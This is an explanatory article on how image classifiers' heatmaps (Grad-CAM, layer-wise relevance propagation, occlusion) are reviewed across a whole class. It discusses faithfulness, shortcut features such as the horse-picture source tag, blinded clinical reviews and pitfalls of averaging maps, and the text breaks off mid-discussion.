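# Reading a classifier's heatmaps class by class: finding the image regions it relies on, and the risk of seeing patterns in a few examples

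## Heatmaps, predicted classes and the review of a whole class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule they apply. A heatmap is an attempt to recover part of that rule for a single picture. It scores each part of the picture by how much it counted towards one class, and the scores are usually drawn as colours over the image. Heatmaps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps. In a class review, people look through the heatmaps of many pictures that the classifier put in one class and note which regions often score high, to find out how it handles that class in general. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such reviews.

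### From a picture to a predicted class

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and passes it through a series of layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found that the second layer of one such network responded to corners and edges, and the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. The last layer yields one number per class, the class score. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

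$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$. Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, in this case cat.

The true class comes from a human label and differs from the predicted class whenever the classifier errs, which can be often. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) worked with a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For the malignant class, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.53. Roughly a quarter of the scans it called malignant had another label, and it assigned nearly half of the truly malignant scans to another class. Someone reviewing "the malignant heatmaps" would therefore see a rather different set of scans depending on whether they selected them by true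 class or predicted class.

When reviewing a whole class, it is normally best to sort heatmaps by predicted class, because a heatmap is supposed to explain what the classifier did. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* gives an example. Its "Watermark Model" learned to tell cats from dogs on data in which every cat picture had a watermark in the corner. It then classified most unmarked cats as dogs, and marked dogs as cats. Sorting by true class would group cats classified correctly because of the watermark with cats classified as dogs because they lacked it. Sorting by predicted class would group the pictures classified as cats because of the watermark, including those of dogs.

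Most methods can produce a map for any class, not only the predicted one, so one must also choose which class score to explain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took pictures that a standard network had misclassified and drew one map for the correct class and one for the predicted class. The map for the predicted class made some of the mistakes look quite reasonable.

### Three ways of making a heatmap

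The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes these maps as noisy. Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise by working deeper inside the network, and is now the usual choice in several fields. Of the 78 studies reviewed in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), 48 used Grad-CAM or a close variant. In brain imaging, Grad-CAM is the most used method and layer-wise relevance propagation the second most used, according to *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025).

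Grad-CAM starts from a convolutional layer, usually the last. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, the channels, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The method takes the class score before the softmax and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every channel. It then averages the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r,s} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{r,s}}$$

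$A^k_{r,s}$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $r$ and column $s$, and $N$ is the number of cells. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer had only two channels. One has the value 2 in the upper-left cell and a weight of 0.5; the other has the value 3 in the lower-right cell and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 1.0 in the upper left and −1.2 in the lower right, and the ReLU keeps the 1.0 but sets the −1.2 to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues chose to remove negative values because negative cells probably belong to other classes. As a result, a Grad-CAM map never shows which regions counted against the class.

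The map is the size of the layer's grid, which is small because the network shrinks the picture from layer to layer. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), the last block of the common network ResNet-50 gives 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The software then enlarges the 49 numbers to the full size by blending smoothly between neighbours, which gives the finished image its soft contours. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, warn that the enlargement adds artefacts and hides fine detail. Such a map can separate a corner from the centre, but it can't reliably separate a small tag from the grass around it.

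Software commonly rescales a heatmap's values to run from 0 to 1 before enlarging it, as the worked example in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) illustrates. Colours can then be compared within one map but not between maps, because the brightest spot in every map has a value of 1, whether the evidence behind it was strong or weak.

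Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes how these patches take over the role of the convolutional grid, so that Grad-CAM still works after some adaptation. Poolpol and colleagues point out that plain attention maps aren't tied to any output class, which makes them a poor basis for statements about a particular class.

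Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score itself and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the score backwards from the output to the pixels, and at each layer every neuron hands on what it has received to the neurons that fed it. The shares follow the size of each contribution:

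$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$ to distribute; $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ below it and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection between them. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it gets from each. Take an output score of 6 that arose from contributions of 5, 2 and −1. Those three neurons receive relevances of 5, 2 and −1, which again sum to 6. If the neuron with 5 drew on two pixels in the ratio of 3 to 2, it passes 3 to one and 2 to the other. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares the process to current in an electric circuit, where what flows into a junction also flows out. At the end the pixel scores add up to the output:

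$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The equality is exact except for what the network's constant terms and some numerical stabilisers absorb, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) explains. Like Grad-CAM, LRP normally starts from the score before the softmax. Unlike Grad-CAM, it can keep negative values, so a map can show evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the sum condition doesn't determine a unique map. Several redistribution rules satisfy it, and two of them can produce different maps of the same decision.

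Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. One covers a patch of the picture, runs the classifier again, records how far the class score or probability drops, then moves the patch and repeats. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square. When the square hid a pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still in view, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

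A made-up case shows the arithmetic. A cat-or-dog classifier gives a picture a cat probability of 0.90. Divide the picture into nine squares and cover them one at a time:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.88 (drop 0.02) | 0.85 (drop 0.05) | 0.89 (drop 0.01) |
| Centre | 0.87 (drop 0.03) | 0.70 (drop 0.20) | 0.88 (drop 0.02) |
| Bottom | 0.30 (drop 0.60) | 0.86 (drop 0.04) | 0.90 (drop 0.00) |

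The nine drops make up the heatmap. The lower-left square is by far the brightest, and covering it changes the prediction to dog. The cat's face, in the middle, matters less. The drops add up to 0.97, more than the original score of 0.90, so unlike LRP values, they aren't shares of the score.

Occlusion takes one extra run of the classifier for each hidden square, so nine squares take nine runs and a 14 by 14 grid takes 196. A finer grid can also give a worse result. Google PAIR found that at higher resolution occlusion no longer picked out the watermark corner, because each small box hid only part of what the model was using. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) explains a further problem with using probabilities. They must sum to one, so a change in the evidence for one class changes the probabilities of all the others. In the earlier example with scores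 of 3, 1 and 0, suppose a patch hides something dog-like and the dog score falls from 1 to 0. The cat probability rises from 0.84 to 0.91, although the cat score hasn't changed.

The three methods therefore measure different things, and their maps may disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 pictures and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that the regions had the same order in both maps. This correlation is weak, though higher than those for the rival methods they tried.

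### Reliance, shortcuts and faithful maps

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. This definition doesn't involve heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this reliance for marks that had accompanied a particular class in training. They took pictures that lacked the mark and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the mark, and estimated how often the prediction switched to the mark's class. They treated a model as reliant on the mark if this frequency was above 0.85, and as not reliant on any mark if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

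A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the data but has no real connection to it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports one example, a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset. Shortcuts are also called spurious signals or Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces. Some authors use "shortcut" only when a model relies on the feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that follows this usage, separates two origins. Some correlations exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, and others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey adds that whether a feature is proper evidence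 depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the water would be the evidence and the bird the distraction. A heatmap can't show this, and Adebayo and colleagues leave the judgment to people who know the subject. A doctor, for example, would know that a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand gives no information about the patient's age.

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the model used, whether or not this looks sensible to a person. Poolpol and colleagues are slightly stricter, requiring it to mark every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. A plausible heatmap marks what a person would expect. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network would learn the cross, a faithful map would mark it, and a radiologist would probably call the map bad. A plausible but unfaithful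 map is more dangerous, because it covers the lesion and so looks right, even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined networks trained to produce plausible explanations and found that more plausible maps did not imply less reliance on a shortcut. Published studies often don't test whether their maps reflect what the network relies on. In the fetal ultrasound review, 63 of the 78 studies used some explanation method, but only 22 reported a quantitative test of faithfulness.

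### From one decision to a class

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap explains only one decision. This would hardly matter for a simple linear classifier, since each feature has the same weight for every input. Neural networks aren't linear, and the features that matter can change from picture to picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships, where the wheelhouse matters most in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. A heatmap can show that the sails mattered in one picture, but one heatmap, or five that happen to show sailing boats, can't support the general claim that the classifier recognises ships by their sails.

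A class review tries to get from statements about individual images to a statement about the whole class. Each of its five steps involves an inference that the reviewer may not notice making.

1. Choose the images, for instance 50 that the classifier called "cat". The reviewer infers that these 50 resemble the rest of the pile. Selection can undermine that. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, used one hundred images per class and discarded mislabelled and ambiguous ones. This gives a clear picture of the typical case, at the price of the odd cases.

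2. Compute a heatmap for each image, with one method and for one class score. The inference is that the maps are faithful. The choice of score matters as well: to confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the class that the shortcut goes with, on images that contain it.

3. View the maps side by side. Here the reviewer takes it that equal colours mean equal importance and that equal positions are comparable. Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 breaks the first assumption, and differences in framing and cropping can break the second.

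4. Note the regions that recur. The reviewer infers that the repetition comes from the classifier, and neither from chance nor from the habits of photographers, who tend to put the subject in the middle. Counting can replace impressions at this point. The pneumonia study with the 7 by 7 maps divided each lung into three zones and reported the average heat in each of the six.

5. State a conclusion, such as "the model relies on the watermark". This is the longest leap. A heatmap marks pixels without naming what they depict, as Hinns and Martens stress, so the word "watermark" is the reviewer's own contribution. And "relies" is a claim about what would happen if the mark changed, while a reviewer with Grad-CAM or LRP maps has changed nothing.

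Sorting images by predicted class before reviewing their heatmaps can also hide the effect of a missing watermark. The heatmaps in the "cat" pile can show that the model relies on the watermark, but the unmarked cats are in the "dog" pile because they lack it. Google PAIR trained another model on data in which only half of the cat pictures had the watermark. The model classified many unmarked cats as dogs, and very few of their heatmaps highlighted the empty corner.

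Researchers disagree about what people can learn by looking at individual heatmaps. Some think careful viewing can reveal what a model uses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues recommend it as an efficient way to assess a classifier from few examples. Others want the pattern computed over the whole class, and Hinns and Martens say that finding recurring patterns by going through large numbers of maps by hand is infeasible. The most sceptical view is that heatmaps alone cannot show what a model relies on. The results of Adebayo and colleagues support this view, since their maps sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

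## The case for looking through many heatmaps by eye

Most ways of checking a classifier for shortcuts require knowing in advance what the shortcut might be. To measure whether a model relies on a watermark, a researcher has to know that the watermark exists before adding or removing it. To compare accuracy on marked and unmarked pictures, somebody has to have recorded which is which. A person looking through heatmaps doesn't need this information. If many heatmaps highlight the same odd region, the viewer can go back to the pictures and see what is there. This is the best argument for the practice, and it rests on a few real discoveries, the best known of which involves pictures of horses.

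### The source tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty classes that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier. A Fisher vector classifier describes small patches from all over the picture, summarises in one long vector how they differ from a set of typical patches, and applies a linear rule to that vector. They extended layer-wise relevance propagation to this older design so that they could get heatmaps for both classifiers.

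The trouble with horses didn't show in the scores. Bach and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a class above those that don't. Over all classes, the Fisher vector classifier reached 60.0% and the network 72.1%. The gap was much wider for birds, at 45.9% against 80.8%. For horses the scores were 80.5% and 81.6%, so someone who only needed to find horses could have picked either classifier.

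For one horse picture, the network's heat lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's heat lay in the bottom-left corner. A closer look there revealed a copyright tag, the source tag already mentioned, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry at the bottom or bottom left. Lapuschkin and colleagues say nobody had noticed it in almost a decade. They suspect that people who check such pictures look at the objects they expect to see. That would explain why a heatmap helped, because it gave them a reason to look in the corner.

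They then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened markedly, and in the printed examples it no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier had also correctly labelled a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as a car, but when they pasted the tag into it, the prediction changed to horse. The classifier therefore needed the tag to recognise those particular horses. The pasting result is stronger because it shows that the tag could produce the prediction "horse" with no horse in the picture. The meadow may have contributed, but it wasn't enough without the tag.

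Lapuschkin and colleagues also suggest why only one of the two classifiers relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate summaries for eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. A mark that always appears in the same place therefore has a strong effect on a few of the numbers in those summaries, and the linear rule can give them large weights. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, so the tag was less useful to it.

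Only a minority of the horse pictures have the tag, so it can't explain how the classifier handles the rest. Many of the others come from riding competitions, where the hurdles gave the classifier another cue. A cluster analysis of the heatmaps later separated four strategies for "horse", two of them based on the tag. A viewer who saw only competition pictures would have drawn a different conclusion about the same classifier.

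A second finding was that the Fisher vector classifier's heat for boats lay on the water. The boats themselves often counted against the class, with negative scores on sails and hulls that hid the water. A person standing in front of the water also received negative scores, although nearly a third of the boat pictures contain people. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier predicted "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. Accuracy on the benchmark could not have revealed this reliance on water, since nearly all the benchmark's boats are on water.

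Lapuschkin and colleagues also missed a pattern when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand, and found it only through the cluster analysis. The network accepts only square pictures, so their software filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this mostly produced strips of plain blue, which the network learned to use. The researchers call expert viewing laborious and costly, and say that it doesn't scale well. Viewers can find regions worth investigating this way, but they learn much less when they find nothing.

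### Wolves, huskies and planted snow

Specialists discovered the horse tag, and several of them had helped invent the method behind the maps. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether other people could spot a shortcut too. Their explanations came from LIME, which uses a simple model to approximate a classifier's behaviour around one picture, then shows the parts of the picture that have the most weight in that model.

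They deliberately built the shortcut into the training data, picking twenty photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. On sixty further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Then 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions. Eight were correct, one labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and one labelled a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

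| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes for so little material, but the design made the task easy. Every wolf picture used for training contained snow, whereas the horse tag appeared in only a fifth of its class. Snow also covers a lot of a photograph, and the ten pictures included one error of each kind, so an attentive student could work out the rule unaided, as 12 apparently did. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the gain may come from the second look. The experiment shows that people with some training can recognise a conspicuous shortcut once an explanation marks it. Shortcuts that are small or appear in only some of the pictures are harder to recognise.

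Another experiment in the same paper, this time on text, shows how badly an accuracy score can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from the original newsgroup posts, which contain giveaways such as headers and authors' names. The other had learned from the posts with many of these giveaways removed. The first classifier was more accurate on test posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Groups of 100 online workers, who were not machine learning experts, looked at explanations for six documents and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at choosing the second one, even though it had scored lower on the newsgroup test posts.

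### A blinded review of retinal photographs

Open-ended viewing is especially attractive when a classifier can do something that experts can't. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained models on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The models predicted age to within about three years on average and gender with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors had not thought that either could be predicted from a retina, so nobody could have made a good list in advance of image regions to check.

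To find out which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues ran the best-designed review of heatmaps discussed here. For each prediction, they made maps for 100 randomly chosen photographs. They shuffled the maps into a set of 800 and gave them to three ophthalmologists without telling them what any map was meant to explain. The supplement to the journal version, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018), reproduces the screen the doctors saw, which showed a photograph with its map and a form for recording the highlighted features. The results cover seven predictions. Each figure is the percentage of maps on which the doctors agreed that the feature was highlighted, and one map could highlight several features.

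| Prediction | Optic disc | Vessels | Nonspecific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 33% | 95% | 38% |
| Gender | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| Smoking | 25% | 91% | 38% |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 32% | 78% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 14% | 98% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 5% | 29% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 6% | 1% | 99% |

The optic disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The doctors saw all the maps in one shuffled pile, so each row of the table is a check on the others. They agreed that vessels were highlighted in 98 of the 100 maps for systolic pressure and in 1 of the 100 for body mass index. A tendency to see vessels everywhere would have raised the count for body mass index too. If the doctors had known which maps explained blood pressure, a critic could say that they found vessels there because doctors expect blood pressure to affect vessels.

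The unspecific rows at the bottom are as informative as the others. Many maps for diastolic pressure and body mass index were uniform or marked the circular border of the photograph, which isn't part of the eye. Poplin and colleagues think the signal for these predictions may be spread over the whole image. Another plausible explanation for the body mass index maps is that the model learned little, since its predictions explained only 13% of the variation between patients. But that explanation fails for other rows. Predictions of diastolic pressure explained 32% of the variation, almost as much as the 36% for systolic pressure, yet the two sets of maps have little in common. Predictions of HbA1c explained only 9%, yet 78% of the maps highlighted vessels, so a region that recurs across many maps doesn't show that the model predicts well.

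The maps also didn't come from the models whose accuracy Poplin and colleagues report. The reported results are averages over ten large Inception-v3 networks. For the maps, the team trained a separate, smaller and less powerful network for each prediction, using soft attention, a layer that gives every position in the picture a weight. According to the supplement, this layer is a grid of 73 by 73 cells for a picture 587 pixels wide. The 78% for the optic disc and the AUC of 0.97 therefore describe different gender models. The small networks learned from the same photographs and may have picked up the same cues as the large ones, but the review didn't test this.

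### Showing every map, and finding no pattern

Readers of a typical paper see a handful of heatmaps and have to trust that the rest look similar. Sánchez Fernández, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning in rare disease. Detection of tubers in tuberous sclerosis complex*, put the maps for all 436 of their test images online, so readers can check them all. Tuberous sclerosis is a rare genetic disease, and tubers are malformed patches in the brain that show up on MRI scans. The network distinguished slices with tubers from slices of patients with normal scans, and was right in 95% of cases. The researchers knew that earlier models had recognised a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. To rule out a similar shortcut, they made two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and plain gradients, and concluded that the network "clearly" based its decisions on tubers.

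Anyone who doubts this can check, which is an advantage. But the conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the paper describes no blinded rating and doesn't report how many maps marked a tuber. It also can't apply to the 226 control images, which contain no tubers. The discussion of errors is the most informative part. In one image with a faint tuber, the maps marked the correct region, but the network put the probability of a tuber at only 4%. A viewer who saw only the map would have counted it as a success. In another image, the network missed the tuber and the maps didn't help explain why. Maps that look right on clear cases also don't guarantee that the model will cope with harder ones. On 259 slices from six further patients, set aside as especially difficult, the network detected only 67% of the slices with tubers.

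Heatmaps can be hard to interpret for a class defined by the absence of something, as Kletz, Schoeffmann and Husslein (2019) found in *Learning the representation of instrument images in laparoscopy videos*. Laparoscopy is keyhole surgery with a camera in the abdomen. Their network sorted video frames into those with surgical instruments and those without, with 98% accuracy in cross-validation. In the maps for instrument frames, the bright regions followed the instruments. The maps for frames without instruments had no common pattern. Sometimes the whole frame was bright, sometimes a small region in the centre, and "quite often" a small region in a corner.

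Kletz and colleagues concluded that the bright regions were arbitrary and that the tissue didn't seem to cause them. They suggested that this might be why the network tended to mistake frames filmed outside the patient for instrument frames. Instruments enter the picture from the edge, so a reviewer who had drawn five maps and found a bright corner in three could have reported that the network checks the corners before deciding that there are no instruments. A review has to allow for the conclusion that the maps have no bright region in common.

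### Random choice, blinding and checklists

When maps are chosen at random, a count from them can be used to estimate how common a pattern is in the whole class. The 95 age maps with highlighted vessels support such an estimate for age maps in general, which eight well-chosen examples can't do. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* shows eight sample maps from networks that predict a patient's sex. The heat lies mostly on the macula, the centre of sharp vision, for women, and on the optic disc and outer vessels for men. The pattern reportedly held for the remaining test images that the network had classified correctly, but the misclassified images, which were left out, are some of the most useful cases. If the heat also lay on the macula when the network misclassified a man's eye as a woman's, that would link the region to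 the prediction and not just to the patient's sex. The study reasonably presents its pattern as a hypothesis.

A random sample isn't always the best for finding problems, though. In the newsgroup experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a procedure that picks examples to cover as many important features as possible with little repetition. People who saw these examples chose the better classifier more often than people who saw random ones. The researchers left open how to make such a selection for images. Varied examples help to discover a rare cue, but estimating how common it is requires a random sample.

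Counts also need something to be compared with. Arimura, Komori and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model for Detecting the Eyes Receiving Glaucoma Medications*, trained a network to tell from a photograph of the front of the eye whether a patient was using glaucoma drops. It did this better than five glaucoma specialists, with an AUC of 0.90 against their average of 0.75. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for all 200 test images and recorded which of three regions were highlighted:

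| Region | Treated eyes | Untreated eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Cornea and iris | 35% | 45% |
| White of the eye around the cornea | 55% | 56% |
| Eyelids and lashes | 75% | 47% |

More than half of the maps for treated eyes mark the white of the eye, but the right-hand column, for untreated eyes, shows that this isn't a sign of treatment. The difference for the eyelids is statistically significant and makes medical sense, because common glaucoma drops lengthen the lashes and darken the lids. But Arimura and colleagues don't report who annotated the maps or whether the annotators knew which eyes had been treated. Someone who knows about the side effects and sees a faint glow near the lid may well tick "eyelid" more readily for a treated eye. The columns also group eyes by actual treatment, and the network misjudged some eyes in both groups, so the percentages don't describe its predicted classes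 exactly.

Using several raters guards against one person's habits, provided they are asked the right question. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 ophthalmologists, from residents to retina specialists, rated heatmaps of retinal scans with a structured questionnaire. The study of cardiovascular risk used only three doctors. However, the ophthalmologists rated the maps for clinical plausibility, after two reviewers had screened out methods whose maps looked weak, artificial or anatomically implausible. This is a sensible way to find maps that doctors will accept, but it would be self-defeating as a way to find shortcuts, because a faithful map of a shortcut looks implausible.

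A fixed checklist makes raters' answers countable, but it also partly limits them to features someone already suspected, which viewing the maps by eye was supposed to avoid. The results table of Poplin and colleagues has columns for vessels, the optic disc and nonspecific features, but none for the macula, and it pools the maps of men and women. It therefore could not have shown whether their gender model used the macula for women and the optic disc for men, as the later study of diabetic patients suggests for its own networks. One remedy is to look freely through a first batch of maps, write the checklist from what turns up, and have blinded raters apply it to a second batch that nobody has seen.

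## Averaging heatmaps by position, and what a bright centre or edge means

When raters tick features on a checklist, the count depends on their judgment and on whoever wrote the list. An average map avoids both problems. One takes the heatmaps of a class, adds up the values at each position and divides by the number of maps:

$$\bar{H}^c_{r,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H^c_{i,r,s}$$

$H^c_{i,r,s}$ is the value of map $i$ for class $c$ at row $r$ and column $s$, and $n$ is the number of maps. Averaging is the simplest way to compute a pattern over a whole class. Two people who start from the same maps get the same average, and averaging a thousand maps takes hardly more effort than averaging fifty. But the average is easy to misread because it keeps only the position of the heat, and it can be bright at the centre or edges for reasons unrelated to the class.

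### Scaling, signs and confidence

Before averaging, one has to decide whether to scale each map. For example, suppose there are two maps with only two regions each. The first has 8 in the corner and 2 in the centre, and the second has 0.1 in the corner and 0.4 in the centre. The plain average is 4.05 for the corner and 1.2 for the centre, almost entirely because of the first map. Dividing each map by its highest value gives (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), so both regions average 0.625. The plain average shows where most of the total heat lies, while the scaled average gives every image equal weight.

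Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, faced this choice when they studied classifiers for skin lesions. Doctors often mark biopsy sites with ink, and the researchers wanted to know how much heat fell on the ink across a dataset. They averaged over ink pixels rather than fixed positions, but the scaling problem is the same. Heat values from different images may not be comparable, so the researchers accept a plain mean only when the scores in each map add up to the model's confidence. Otherwise they advise scaling within each image or across the dataset.

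Pfau and colleagues also tried a measure that rescaling can't affect: the share of each image's highest-scoring pixels that lie on the ink. This gave much the same picture as the mean for Grad-CAM, but not for a gradient method that roughly satisfies the sum condition, so the choice of summary can change the result. Comparing models is harder still. A statistical test couldn't tell apart the confidence values of two of their models, yet the models' heat values differed clearly. They concluded that each model needs its own scaling.

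Another choice is whether to keep negative values when averaging. Suppose a region scores +0.5 in half of the images and −0.5 in the rest. Its average is 0, the same as for a region that the classifier ignores. Setting negative values to zero first raises the average to 0.25. Grad-CAM already does this, but with LRP the researcher has to choose, and one study may need both versions. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* ranks brain areas by the absolute size of their average relevance, which brings out areas that count strongly for or against the diagnosis. But it uses only positive relevance to measure how much of the evidence lies on the lesions.

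Averaging LRP heatmaps can unintentionally give more weight to images classified with high confidence, because each map's values add up to the class score. An image with a score of 6 contributes three times as much relevance as one with a score of 2. Scaling each map to the same total removes this weighting, and then multiplying each map by the predicted probability restores a similar one. Weighting by confidence suits a study of the clearest cases, while equal weights are better for finding a shortcut that decides the prediction in doubtful cases.

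### Aligned images and loose photographs

An average by position only makes sense if a position means roughly the same thing in every image. In a frontal chest X-ray, the heart and lungs are always in about the same place. In face pictures cropped around the eyes, the mouth is always near the bottom. Brain researchers register their scans, using software to fit each brain to a standard template. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* averages heatmaps of registered scans. Its average maps for Alzheimer's patients have high relevance in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the maps for women and men look alike. The averages for healthy subjects show little relevance, but the colour scale comes from the patients' average and displays only the top 10% of values, so weaker patterns in healthy brains would be invisible.

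The multiple sclerosis study used only linear registration, which can shift, turn and stretch a brain as a whole but can't match every fold, so it warns that relevance may be slightly out of place on the atlas. This hardly matters for large regions. Chest X-rays are alike enough in layout that *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) could lay a lung outline over its maps for whole groups of images. The shortcut evidence lay outside the lungs, while the evidence for the actual task generally overlapped them.

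Even when the anatomy lines up across images, the evidence for a class can appear in different places. Fluid around the lungs, for example, can collect on either side. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) considers this problem for a dataset of chest X-rays where the signs of shortcut learning were spread over many regions. The shortcuts themselves might be diffuse, or the spread might only reflect that the evidence for fluid moves from patient to patient. Further comparisons favoured diffuse shortcuts but didn't settle the question.

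In ordinary photographs, the same cell may show sky in one picture and a dog's ear in the next. One remedy is to align the objects before averaging. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) did this for detectors, programs that find objects and draw a box around each. It cropped every detected object with some of its surroundings, resized the crops to a common size for the class, and averaged the maps. For people, the upper body mattered most. For sinks, the average map showed heat above the box, where the tap usually is. The detector had learned to use the tap, although the annotators hadn't counted it as part of the sink.

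In the same paper, the researchers tested the method on a planted shortcut. They put a blue dot at the top-left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training data, then trained a detector on these images. The average map for hydrants had a conspicuous bright spot in that corner, and a dot placed on background could make the detector report a hydrant. Without alignment, the average probably wouldn't have revealed the dot, because the hydrants were in different parts of the photographs and the bright spot would have been spread across the map.

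### When the average describes no image

Even with perfect alignment, an average heatmap can describe a strategy that the model never uses. Suppose each image is divided into left, centre and right, and the heatmap values are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for fifty images and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for another fifty. The mean is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), and anyone who sees only the mean would conclude that the model relies on both sides of each image, when it relies mainly on one. The mean would be the same if all hundred heatmaps were (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and the model did rely on both sides every time.

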